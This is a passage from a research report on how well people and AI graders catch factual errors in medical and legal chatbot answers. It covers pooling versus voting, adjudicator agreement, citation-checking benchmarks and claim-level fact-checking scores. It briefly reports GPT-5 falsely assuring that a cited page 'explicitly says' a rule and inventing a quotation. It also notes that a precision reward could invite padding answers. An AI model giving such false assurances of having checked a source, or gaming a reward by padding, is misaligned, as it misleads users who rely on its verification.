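Majority voting improves on a single grader when each grader is right more often than not. For finding errors in long answers, the relevant number is recall, and 21% is well below half. With three independent annotators, the majority catches an error only if two or all three of them flag it:

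3 × 0.21² × 0.79 + 0.21³ ≈ 0.11

The panel catches about 11% of errors, roughly half as many as one annotator working alone. The alternative is to pool the flags, which means sending every passage that anyone flagged to a reviewer. An error then escapes only if all three annotators miss it:

1 − 0.79³ ≈ 0.51

More annotators widen the gap:

| Independent annotators | Errors caught by majority vote | Errors that reach a reviewer if flags are pooled |
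|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 3 | 11% | 51% |
| 5 | 7% | 69% |

A panel's vote can be accurate overall and still miss most errors. If 8 passages in 100 contain errors and a panel of three catches about one of them, the panel is still right about 93 of the 100. *A Model for Imbalanced Label Aggregation* (2026) gives the same warning about rare defects in general, and says most methods of combining labels are designed for overall accuracy rather than for finding the rare class. Some annotators are good at recognising sound items but poor at spotting faulty ones, a difference that a single reliability score per person doesn't capture.

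Pooling also combines the annotators' false alarms, but at these precisions there are relatively few. For every 100 errors, three annotators with 87% precision would send a reviewer about 51 real errors and 9 passages with no error. Adding GPT-5, at 71% recall, would raise the share of errors that reach the reviewer from about 51% to about 86%, if its misses were unrelated to theirs.

Real graders are unlikely to be so independent. If all three annotators noticed only the same easy 21% of the errors, voting and pooling would both catch just those. Mixing different kinds of readers should help, because they are less likely to overlook the same things. Researchers who test search engines have long pooled results this way, collecting the top results from several systems and having people judge only those.

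Pooling also found extra errors outside medicine. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) describes a dataset of texts that annotators checked against a source document. A language model proposed further errors and human experts filtered them, which raised the total by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. Two people annotated 150 examples and agreed 88% of the time, with a kappa of 0.73. The adjudicators of medical answers, who had no single document to check against, agreed much less.

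### How reliable the adjudicators were

At least two adjudicators of the same kind judged each passage in a small random subset of the disputed passages. General practitioners agreed with each other 81% of the time and fact-checkers 67%, but agreement among the general practitioners was close to zero after correcting for chance.

Chance-corrected agreement is often low when nearly every item gets the same label. Two people who each randomly marked nine passages in ten as wrong would agree 82% of the time, so the adjudicators' 81% is no better than chance. Their result therefore doesn't prove that they lacked skill, but the study has little evidence that general practitioners can consistently pick out the sound passages when most are faulty.

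The two groups also disagreed with each other, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.18. One dispute concerned Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection. The chatbot had written that it can leave teenagers with lasting fatigue and dizziness, and a first-pass annotator objected. The fact-checker searched the sites of major clinics, found no mention of these effects and recorded an error. The general practitioner thought the statement was correct, since some people do have this complication. A web page may omit a real complication because the page is short, so the omission doesn't prove that the claim is false.

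Reviewers can reach the same verdict on an answer while disagreeing about one of its claims. Another answer said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200% to 300% of the usual calories. The fact-checker found a children's hospital document that gives 30% to 50% extra for many teenagers, but the general practitioner wrote that many children need two to three times the usual intake. Both still recorded a major error because the passage contained other mistakes, such as presenting a drink sold for people with diabetes as a cystic fibrosis product.

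The earlier comments strongly influenced the final labels. Before reading them, the general practitioners found errors in 65% of the passages, found none in 22%, and said they couldn't judge the other 12% without research. Afterwards they found errors in 85%, including all but two of the passages they had felt unable to judge.

The survey's wording encouraged this by asking the physicians to judge the passage again "assuming the comments are correct". For a passage they couldn't assess, their second answer shows only that the comment would describe an error if it were true. Their first judgments are better evidence, but not entirely independent, because the survey had already told them that some reviewers had noticed problems. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what short texts reveal about their writers, keeps annotators' judgments more independent by having them commit to a label before they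 see the model's. The MDHJudgments data include both the first and final verdicts, so other researchers can recalculate the results using only the first.

Some of the "missed" errors were also outside the annotators' instructions. Annotators did not have to verify references, but the general practitioners could count an incorrect or non-existent publication as a minor error. Of the passages the general practitioners found faulty, 21% had at least one comment about citations. Many of those passages also had other problems, so subtracting them would not give a corrected recall. The wider definition of error cannot explain all the missed errors, because the physicians judged 35% of the disputed passages to contain a major error before they read any comments.

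Another gap has the opposite effect and may make the published recall figures too high, for people and model alike. Nobody reviewed the passages that the annotators and GPT-5 all passed, so any errors in them are missing from the reference. Suppose two annotators each catch 20% of errors and a model catches 70%, all independently. Together they would miss 19% of the errors (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.3). Measured against only the errors found, each annotator's recall would appear to be 25% and the model's 87%.

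GPT-5 had another advantage because its flags helped determine which passages the adjudicators saw. To check how much this mattered, Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times with the same prompt, and did the same with Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the new verdicts had contributed to the reference.

| Median of nine new runs | Adjudicators | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | general practitioners | 82% | 67% |
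| GPT-5 | fact-checkers | 81% | 74% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | general practitioners | 83% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | fact-checkers | 81% | 65% |

Recall fell by 4 to 6 points for GPT-5 and was even lower for Gemini, but both models still had much higher recall than a single annotator. The drop in precision is harder to interpret because some of the new flags fell on passages that no adjudicator had examined, and these count as false alarms even if they are correct.

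### Checking a dataset that experts had already labelled

The low recall could have been specific to these annotators, so Cecil and Freedman tried GPT-5 on another group's dataset, from *MedExpert* (Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues, 2026). For that dataset, clinicians wrote questions about prenatal care and young adult mental health, and clinical experts annotated 540 chatbot answers for accuracy and completeness.

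General practitioners adjudicated 124 passages where GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels. GPT-5 had flagged errors in 65 passages that the original experts had passed, and the adjudicators upheld 51 of those flags (78%). The experts had flagged the other 59, which GPT-5 had passed, and the adjudicators upheld 32 of those flags (54%). Both the original experts and GPT-5 therefore missed real errors, and the adjudicators rejected some of the experts' flags. These percentages apply only to the disputed passages and are weak evidence of the error rate in the rest of the dataset.

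The new errors varied in importance. One answer described a patient lying with her feet in stirrups during amniocentesis, a test in which a clinician draws fluid from the womb through the abdomen. Stirrups aren't normally used, but this mistake probably wouldn't harm anyone. The answer also called mild bleeding afterwards normal, although it can be a reason to contact a clinician. The experts who did the original annotation focused on potential clinical harm, so they may have noticed some of the harmless mistakes and left them out on purpose, but that is a less likely explanation for missing the bleeding claim.

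Benchmarks that developers label only once can therefore undercount errors, even when experts do the labelling. The effect on a model's score depends on the benchmark. Outside medicine, *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) examined two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. About 42% of the translations in each were faulty, and correcting them shifted estimates of model performance by up to 23 points. With a model flagging the most likely errors, an annotator could bring the labels to 90% accuracy after reviewing 20% of one dataset and 5% of the other.

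### Whole answers and single passages

The first-pass annotators in MDHJudgments also rated each answer as a whole, and these ratings only loosely reflected the errors in the answers. The correlation between an answer's average rating and its share of faulty passages was −0.39, where −1 would mean that a larger share always came with a correspondingly lower rating. Most of the longer answers with a perfect average rating contained at least one faulty passage, and in several, more than half the passages were faulty. Among answers of one or two passages in which every passage had an error, the most common rating was "fully accurate".

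The mismatch arises partly because the annotators gave the ratings, while the adjudicators and GPT-5 identified many of the errors. Annotators can't lower a rating for an error they don't notice. Some may also have noticed a small error but still judged the answer sound. A study that collects only overall ratings would lose most of the information about these errors.

Graders agree more about facts when they judge smaller pieces of text. In *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians graded 300 answers to real patients' questions, sometimes as a whole and sometimes one sentence at a time. Their chance-corrected agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and about 0.90 for sentences. The measure, Randolph's kappa, is calculated as if random ratings would fall evenly across the categories, so it rises when almost everything passes. Since most single sentences are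 correct, some of the improvement may come from physicians agreeing on the easy ones.

Agreement on relevance showed the reverse pattern, at 0.71 for whole answers and about 0.3 for sentences. A sentence about folic acid may look irrelevant until the reader sees the patient's question and the rest of the reply. Omissions pose a similar problem, because no single sentence contains the missing warning. Model graders offer little help with omissions. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three models could tell incomplete medical answers from complete ones. Given a random pair with one of each, the models would have picked the incomplete answer 49% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to review the vast majority of the dataset. GPT-5's high recall for false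 statements doesn't show that it can also detect missing ones.

Sentence-level grading is also slower. Physicians in the study by Bologna and colleagues took an average of 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for a whole-answer rating. The researchers found that grading three sentences instead of six gave similar overall ratings at about half the cost. This helps a developer compare the average quality of two systems. However, if only one of an answer's six sentences contains a dangerous dose, a random sample of three will miss it half the time.

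## Legal citations to real cases that do not support the claim

The fact-checkers of medical answers had to find their own sources, and a web page that left out a complication proved little. In law, the writer is supposed to supply the source, normally by naming the court decision a rule comes from and often the page, so a grader can check the claim against it.

A typical citation is *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, 217 F.R.D. 309, 322 (S.D.N.Y. 2003). The opinion begins on page 309 of volume 217 of a published series, and a federal court in New York issued it in 2003. The support for the lawyer's claim should be on page 322, a number lawyers call a pinpoint.

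A full check has three levels:

| Level | Example of a failure | What can catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The case exists | A chatbot invented the case | A search of a case database |
| The cited page supports the claim | The case is real but says something else | Reading the page |
| The decision is still good law in that jurisdiction | A higher court has since overruled it | A citator, which tracks how later decisions treat a case |

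Hicks (2026) gives a similar list in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs the free case database CourtListener. Hicks also includes arguments that needlessly concede a point and hurt the client. No citation check will find this mistake, and only a lawyer who knows the case is likely to notice it.

Invented cases get most of the attention. Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material made up by AI. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database had reached 2,334 cases by November 2026, though the quarterly count fell from 462 at the start of the year to 376 in the third quarter. Charlotin attributes most of the fall to better AI models. The database also covers misdescriptions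 of real cases, but only those that a court noticed and mentioned, and they are harder to notice than invented cases.

*Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, shows how a filing can pass one level of checking and fail the next. Brinsa (2026) recounts the dispute in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The defendants told the court that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. The plaintiffs' lawyer admitted using an AI tool without checking its citations and filed a corrected version, which removed the quotation marks but still misdescribed the cases.

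### Grading legal research tools by hand

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested three AI research tools sold to lawyers: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. All three use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of legal documents and a language model then writes an answer from the results. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-4 without a database.

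They wrote or collected 202 questions in four categories:

- 80 general research questions, some of them from bar exam preparation
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or date, for example because a court has overturned a case
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case in which a pedestrian committed theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

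The researchers preregistered the questions, filing them publicly before the test, so they could not choose questions afterwards based on how badly the tools did.

Graders first decided whether an answer was *correct*, meaning factually right and relevant. If it was, they checked its sources. A *grounded* answer cites legal documents that support its key claims, and an *ungrounded* one cites nothing for them. A *misgrounded* answer cites a source that says something else or doesn't apply. The researchers illustrate the grades with possible answers to the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

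| Answer | Grade | Final label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, citing *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which established the right | correct and grounded | accurate |
| Yes, citing *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning | correct but misgrounded | hallucinated |
| Yes, with no citation | correct but ungrounded | incomplete |
| No | incorrect | hallucinated |
| The tool declines to answer | refusal | incomplete |

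The definition of a hallucination is wider than the one LexisNexis seems to have had in mind. When the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a 2010 decision from a federal court in Virginia. A checker that only looked up the citation would have passed this answer, because the case is real and the link works. But Judge Wilgarten is fictional. Judge Leonie Brinkema wrote the opinion, and it isn't notable, since only one decision outside the same litigation has ever cited it.

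Other errors took more legal knowledge to detect. Westlaw's tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court held. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI relied on the "undue burden" test from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022. It linked to a different case that describes *Casey* and that no court has overturned. A citator would have shown no warning for the linked case, so the grader had to know that the test was no longer law.

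Three people with legal expertise shared the first grading. A fourth then graded a random sample of 48 answers, spread across the tools and question types, without seeing the earlier grades or talking to the other three. This grader had only the written instructions, so the exercise also tested whether they were clear enough for someone else to use. The two sets of final labels matched on 41 answers (85.4%), with a kappa of 0.77.

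These graders agreed much more closely than physicians did on HealthBench, where kappa was roughly 0.4. The tasks differ, but it probably helps that both graders can consult the same cited opinion. With only 48 answers, though, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 73% and 93%. The researchers also didn't plant known errors to find out how many both graders missed.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
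|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | about 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41% | 25% | 33% | about 45% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | over 1 in 6 | about half |

GPT-4 hallucinated more often than any of the three. The last column, calculated from the others, leaves out refusals and answers without sources. Across all the questions, Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but mainly because it so often failed to give a complete answer. It searches only practice guides written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not cases and statutes.

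Westlaw's tool also wrote longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. A single error was enough to fail an answer. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, answers of Westlaw's length would fail about 31% of the time instead of 21%. Length can therefore explain some of the gap between the two tools, but probably less than half.

These rates describe products as they were between March and May 2024. Companies have since changed both the models and the search software, but people still quote the figures as current. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), for instance, says that such systems "do" hallucinate at rates of 17% to 33%. The grading method is less dated than the figures, but it is slow. Someone has to read each of the 808 answers (202 questions put to four systems) alongside its sources. Magesh and colleagues rejected letting AI tools check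 themselves as unsuitable for work that depends so heavily on fidelity to authority.

### Right case, wrong page

Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, examined whether newer models could take over the reading. Verma took real citations from court opinions and lawyers' briefs, assumed they were sound, and altered them in three ways. The easiest change to spot replaced the cited case with one cited in an unrelated document. A harder one substituted a case cited elsewhere in the same document, often on a similar subject. The hardest kept the right case and changed only the page number.

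Each model received the passage with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or of the whole case if the citation gave no page. It had to say whether the citation supported the claim and give a reason. Verma tested 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running one both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 14 configurations.

| Change to the citation | Caught in court opinions | Caught in briefs |
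|---|---|---|
| Case from an unrelated document | 95–100% | 93–100% |
| Another case from the same document | 74–93% | not tested |
| Wrong page of the right case | 37–61% | 52–83% |

One altered citation came from a passage about the "bespeaks caution" doctrine in securities law, under which clear warnings can keep an optimistic forecast from being misleading. The passage quoted a federal appeals court as saying that "statements must be analyzed in context" and cited *In re Donald J. Trump Casino Securities Litigation*, 7 F.3d 357, 364. Verma changed 364 to 371, a page that describes competition among Atlantic City casinos and doesn't contain the quoted words.

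GPT-5 accepted the citation anyway. It wrote that the case "explicitly says" that courts must consider a statement in its context, and it supplied a quotation that does not appear on the page either.

GPT-5 gave a false assurance of this kind for roughly two-thirds of the wrong pages it missed. Verma attributes this to the models accepting a shared topic as support. Two pages of the same opinion usually concern the same dispute, and often the same statute, so a page can look relevant without stating the rule in question. A wrong case usually concerns a different subject, which makes the mismatch obvious.

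In another example, GPT-5 said that the page it had been given from *SEC v. Chenery* contained the phrase "or with artistic refinement". The phrase actually appears elsewhere in the opinion. The model may have recalled this famous case from training instead of reading the page. Whatever the cause, a lawyer who relied on its explanation would think that someone had checked the quotation.

Ordinary text search, a much simpler tool, can check whether a quotation appears on a page, although it must allow for the brackets and ellipses that lawyers insert. It can't help when the writer paraphrases.

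### More errors caught, more false alarms

Better reading did not always explain why some models caught more wrong pages. The table gives results for five of the configurations on court opinions, first with Verma's ordinary instructions and then with a stricter version.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter | Valid citations flagged, stricter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
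| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |

With the ordinary instructions, GPT-4o had the highest recall of all 14 configurations and Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest, but GPT-4o flagged more than a third of the valid citations. In a brief with 100 citations, 5 of which give the wrong page, Opus would flag about 2 of the errors and 4 valid citations at these rates. GPT-4o would flag about 3 of the errors and 33 valid citations. A lawyer using GPT-4o would therefore have to look up about 30 more citations to find one more error.

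A model can raise fewer false alarms without missing many more errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught nearly as many wrong pages as GPT-4o with about a third of the false alarms. Extended reasoning raised GPT-5.4's recall on court opinions from 48.5% to 59.8% and slightly lowered its false positive rate.

The stricter instructions addressed the mistakes Verma had seen. They required the model to confirm that any quoted words appear on the page, to judge that page and not the case in general, and to say that a page "expressly states" something only if the words or a close paraphrase are there. They also included an example of a wrong page from the right case. Recall on wrong pages rose for every configuration, by 10 to 28 percentage points on court opinions and 7 to 36 points on briefs. The false positive rate also rose, by 1 to 25 points.

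Verma concludes that the instructions made the models more suspicious of every citation without making them more selective. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose false positive rate tripled. It fits Claude Opus 4.6 less well, since that model caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only 1 point more of the valid citations. In the imaginary brief, the share of Opus's flags that were real errors would rise from 32% to 35%, but the model would still miss nearly half the wrong pages.

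### Were the misses really misses?

The scores are accurate only if every altered citation is wrong. Courts repeat themselves, so a page chosen to be wrong may still support the claim. A model that accepts such a citation is right, but the test counts its answer as an error.

Verma asked three legal analysts with litigation experience to judge a sample of altered and unaltered citations without seeing the assumed labels. Their judgments matched the labels 88% of the time for court opinions and 84% for briefs.

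To estimate roughly how much label errors could matter, suppose that 12% of the altered page references in court opinions were acceptable and that a model accepted all of them. A measured recall of 61% would then mean that the model caught 61 of every 88 real errors, or 69%. The best models would still have missed almost a third. For briefs, the same calculation with 16% raises the top score from 83% to about 98%, so label errors could in principle account for almost all of the best models' misses.

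This is close to the worst case, and the evidence for it is limited. The sample had only 23 citations from each source, and some of them were unaltered. Two analysts matched the labels 91% to 96% of the time, while the third matched them 77% of the time on court opinions and 70% on briefs, which may reflect that analyst's own mistakes. The results for briefs are also less certain because at most 145 of those citations had a page number to change.

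Most of the altered page references accompany a quotation, so anyone can check whether the quoted words are on the page. Among the altered citations with quotations that GPT-5 accepted, the words were missing 92% of the time. Label errors therefore can't explain most of GPT-5's misses, at least on citations with quotations.

A wrong page number is also a milder fault than a false account of a case. A reader of the altered *Trump Casino* citation would be annoyed but not misled about the law, because the rule appears seven pages earlier. Verma used page numbers because they allow a controlled test of whether a model reads closely, but acknowledges that the changes may not resemble the mistakes AI tools make when they draft. A model could do badly on page numbers and still detect that a case holds the opposite of what a brief says.

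### When the grader has to find the case

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, tested that kind of error more directly. They took excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when AI-written text was unlikely, and planted five kinds of mistake: invented citations, mismatched case names, wrong pages, altered quotations and misstated holdings. They added 300 statements of what a case decided, which language models wrote and people checked by hand. The tested models worked as agents that could search CourtListener and the web.

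GPT-5 caught 83% of the misrepresented cases and 95% of the altered quotations, but only 53% of the wrong pages. Part of the difficulty was access. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, since much of the official page numbering comes from commercial publishers. Verma's models were given the right page and still missed many errors, so better access would not solve the whole problem.

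The agents raised many false alarms. GPT-5 found 84% of the planted errors, but only 41% of its flags were correct. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its flags were correct. Precision could be even lower in real filings, because half of the brief excerpts contained a planted error. A few of the alarms counted as false pointed to real mistakes, as the agents also found more than ten typing errors made by the briefs' human authors.

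Gaps in CourtListener's database caused some of the other mistakes. The test included 132 correct citations that its lookup could not find. A missing record shows only that this one collection lacks the case, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of these citations as errors and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 did better because it more often checked other sources before deciding.

Neither this test nor Verma's covers the third level of a citation check, which is whether the decision is still good law. CourtListener doesn't record this, and the established citators come with paid subscriptions. Hicks writes that the Free Law Project is building a free citator and testing it against examples of good and bad law that more than 80 volunteer legal experts helped prepare.

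### Whether an authority licenses the claim

A chatbot can cite a real, current rule, describe it accurately and still give the wrong advice. In *Position*, Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026) give the example of someone who lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A chatbot answers yes and cites Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure, which does set a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases. But the next part of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A person who reads the answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

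Taranukhin and Shwartz argue that graders should judge legal accuracy by whether an authority *warrants* a claim, meaning that it entitles someone to make the claim, rather than by whether statements are true and citations are real. Whether it does depends on the claim, the authority and the legal context. The source must exist, support the claim, apply to the facts and jurisdiction, be in force on the relevant date, and have the standing that the answer gives it. For example, an answer can cite a dissenting opinion to support an argument, but can't present it as the law.

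A grader would then have to record much more than "correct" or "misgrounded". For the appeal question, the entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The user has 30 days to appeal |
| Authority offered | Rule 4(a)(1)(A) |
| Context | Federal civil case, judgment already given, opponent is a federal agency |
| Status of the source | Real, in force and binding |
| Support | Partial: the rule covers ordinary civil cases only |
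| What the answer should have done | Narrowed the claim and given the 60-day rule |
| Risk if wrong | High, because it concerns a deadline |

The support field has seven possible values. A source can support the claim directly, by inference or only in part. It can contradict the claim, fail to address it, or fall outside its scope. The last value, "unsettled", applies when valid authorities conflict on a question, and an answer would earn credit for pointing out the conflict.

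Graders would also judge whether the tool should have answered, narrowed the claim, asked for a missing fact, warned the user, corrected a false premise or declined. A complete refusal makes no false claims, but it would lose marks if the tool could safely have explained part of the law.

Some of this is not new. Magesh and colleagues already counted a source from the wrong jurisdiction as misgrounded, and any grader who knew the 60-day rule would mark the chatbot's advice incorrect. The fuller record is more useful for explaining why an answer failed. If the search software found the right rule but the model overstated it, developers need to fix a different part of the system than if the software never found the rule. The record should also catch answers that reach the right conclusion on weak authority.

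It is unclear whether these failures are common enough to justify the work. Taranukhin and Shwartz's trial used six questions and 18 answers that they wrote themselves, with 42 pairs of claims and sources. It shows that people can apply the labels, but not how often real systems fail in these ways. They accept that their method would be harder to justify if the extra detail rarely changed how systems rank or what graders conclude about them.

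Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that a first benchmark of 250 questions, with three prepared answers to each, would take 125 to 250 hours of expert time. It would contain 1,500 to 3,000 pairs of claims and sources, or about five minutes per pair. They acknowledge that hard items could take longer, and five minutes seems short for a grader who may need to read an opinion and check how later courts treated it. Models could propose the labels to save time, but because automated judges share many of the weaknesses being tested, Taranukhin and Shwartz would still have a lawyer confirm every high-risk label.

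## Splitting answers into single claims and checking each one

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose that graders fill in a separate record for each claim in a legal answer. Researchers have automated a simpler version using atomic claims, first for general text and then for medicine.

Suppose the methotrexate reply from the introduction had three sentences: "Methotrexate is a standard treatment for rheumatoid arthritis. Doses usually start at 7.5 mg a day by mouth. Most patients also take folic acid to limit side effects." The procedure has five steps:

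1. A model splits the reply into claims. The second sentence gives three, about the amount, the schedule and the route.
2. The model restores any context that the split removed. "They take it every day" becomes "Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate every day". Without the disease, a page about leukaemia could support the claim.
3. Search software looks for a passage that deals with each claim, on the web or in a fixed collection such as clinical guidelines.
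4. A person or a model judges whether the passage supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
5. A program adds up the verdicts.

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Methotrexate is a standard treatment for rheumatoid arthritis | supported |
| Patients with rheumatoid arthritis usually start at 7.5 mg | supported |
| Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate every day | contradicted |
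| Patients with rheumatoid arthritis can take methotrexate by mouth | supported |
| Most of these patients also take folic acid | supported |
| Folic acid limits the side effects of methotrexate | supported |

Five of the six claims have support, so the reply scores 83%. Unlike a single grade for the whole reply, the separate verdicts show which claim is wrong. But every claim has the same weight, so a potentially fatal schedule lowers the score no more than a minor error about folic acid would.

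The first two steps can introduce errors of their own. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) added separate steps to fill in missing comparisons and conditions and to remove irrelevant or repeated claims. Two doctors then checked 469 claims from 200 sentences and found 96.4% faithful to the original sentence and 96.0% complete enough to stand alone. Careful splitting therefore damages few claims, but even 4% matters when the errors being checked for may be just as rare.

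In *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) tested the whole procedure on questions about cancer and neurology. GPT-4o wrote each answer from guideline passages and split it into claims, typically about seven. The software retrieved new passages for each claim, and GPT-4o judged whether the claim was true. It then rewrote the false claims and revised the answer. Medical raters examined the verdicts and compared the original and revised answers.

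| Questions | False claims caught | Flags that were right | Answers improved | Answers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer, used to refine the prompts | 78% | 66% | 20% | 8% |
| Prostate and breast cancer, new questions | 47% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Real cases from a hospital tumour board | 46% | 85% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Neurology | 52% | 86% | 7.7% | 3% |

The 78% comes from the questions the researchers used to develop the prompts. On the other three sets, the procedure missed about half of the false claims. Only a few per cent of the claims were false, so each of these rates depends on a small number of errors. Still, if such a checker finds no mistakes in an answer, that is weak evidence that there are none.

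### Counting supported claims and missing ones

The simplest way to add up the verdicts is FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on short biographies:

FActScore = supported claims / all claims

This is the precision of the answer. In this report, precision and recall usually describe a grader, but here they describe what the answer contains. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) points out that a precision score favours short answers. A reply that said only "Methotrexate is a standard treatment for rheumatoid arthritis" would score 100%.

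A model can also raise its score by adding safe claims. If the six-claim reply included four more true statements about the drug, its score would rise from 83% to 90%, but the error about the daily dose would remain. Using FActScore as a training reward might therefore increase padding without reducing errors.

SAFE, a method from 2024, addresses the problem of short answers by setting a target number of supported claims, K. If an answer has S supported claims and N unsupported ones, then:

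precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

With K set to 10, the six-claim reply has a precision of 5/6 and a recall of 5/10, so its F1@10 is about 0.63. The one-sentence reply has perfect precision but a recall of only 1/10, so its F1@10 is about 0.18. These scores depend on K, and the six-claim reply would score 0.91 if K were 5. The formula also counts supported claims regardless of their content, so ten true statements about the history of methotrexate would get a perfect F1@10 without telling the patient how to take it.

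Newer methods keep the basic procedure but change what they count. VeriScore leaves times, places and similar details attached to each claim. RefChecker reduces claims to a subject, a relation and an object. VeriFact replaces the arbitrary K with a list of reference facts that a good answer should contain, which makes it possible to score omissions.

Jung and colleagues also used reference facts. They took questions from the objectives of Cochrane reviews, which systematically assess the research on a medical question, and used the reviews' conclusions as reference answers. A model split each conclusion into facts. *Factual recall* is the share of those facts that the AI system's answer supports. A reference answer on methotrexate might contain five facts: the drug's use, the weekly dose, folic acid, the need to agree on a day of the week, and the danger of more frequent doses. A reply that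 correctly gave the first three but omitted the last two, which are safety advice, would have a recall of 60%.

Their version of precision also penalises contradictions. If a review supports six of an answer's ten claims and contradicts one, the answer scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.1) = 0.54. Someone still has to write the reference answer, and every fact in it counts equally, but this score can at least fall when an answer omits a warning.

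On 268 reviews that appeared after the models' training data ended, the AI systems tested left out 55% to 85% of the reference facts, and 45% to 84% of their answers contained at least one claim that the review contradicted. The best of the eight main systems had a combined F1 of 0.337 when the reviews themselves were blocked from web searches. GPT-6.1 Sol, a newer model, later reached 0.411.

A score that low might just mean that the grading is too harsh, so the researchers also graded the review authors' own conclusions as if an AI system had written them. These scored 0.95. The splitting and matching therefore lowered a perfect answer's score by about 0.05, far less than the gap between the reviews and the AI systems.

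Two doctors who labelled samples of the claims agreed with each other 69% of the time on precision (kappa 0.52) and 83% on recall (kappa 0.66). A small model grader, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with them about as often. Deciding whether a conclusion mentions a particular fact seems easier than deciding whether a whole review supports it. The doctors took about six minutes per fact, slightly longer than Taranukhin and Shwartz allowed for a legal claim and its source.

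### Real references that do not support the claim

Many medical AI tools now cite sources, so a grader can check each claim against the source cited for it. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, a system that automates this check. The researchers used it on seven models' answers to 800 medical questions, which produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Between 50% and 90% of the responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Doctors who independently assessed the material backed up these results.

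Even with web search, GPT-4o left about 30% of its statements unsupported, and nearly half of its responses had at least one such statement. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, an article on an earlier version of the study, reports that four of five older models often gave web addresses that didn't work. GPT-4 with a search tool avoided that problem, but up to 30% of its statements were also unsupported. Gemini Pro did worst, with as few as 10% of its responses fully supported. All of these models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current ones, but it is still relevant that search got rid of invented sources without ensuring that real ones supported the claims.

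In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) found an extreme case of the same pattern. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions and cite articles in seven different formats. One format was the article's number in PubMed, the main database of biomedical research. Every number the models gave belonged to a real article, probably because PubMed assigns numbers in sequence and almost any plausible one is in use. But 96% of the articles GPT-4o cited this way, and 86% of those GPT-5 cited, did not support the claim. A grader who checked only whether the references existed would have rated this format the best of the seven.

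The software could not find a matching article for many references written in ordinary citation styles, such as those of medical journals. Of the references it did match, about 43% to 56% did not support the claim. GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4o on this measure, although it made several times as many claims per answer.

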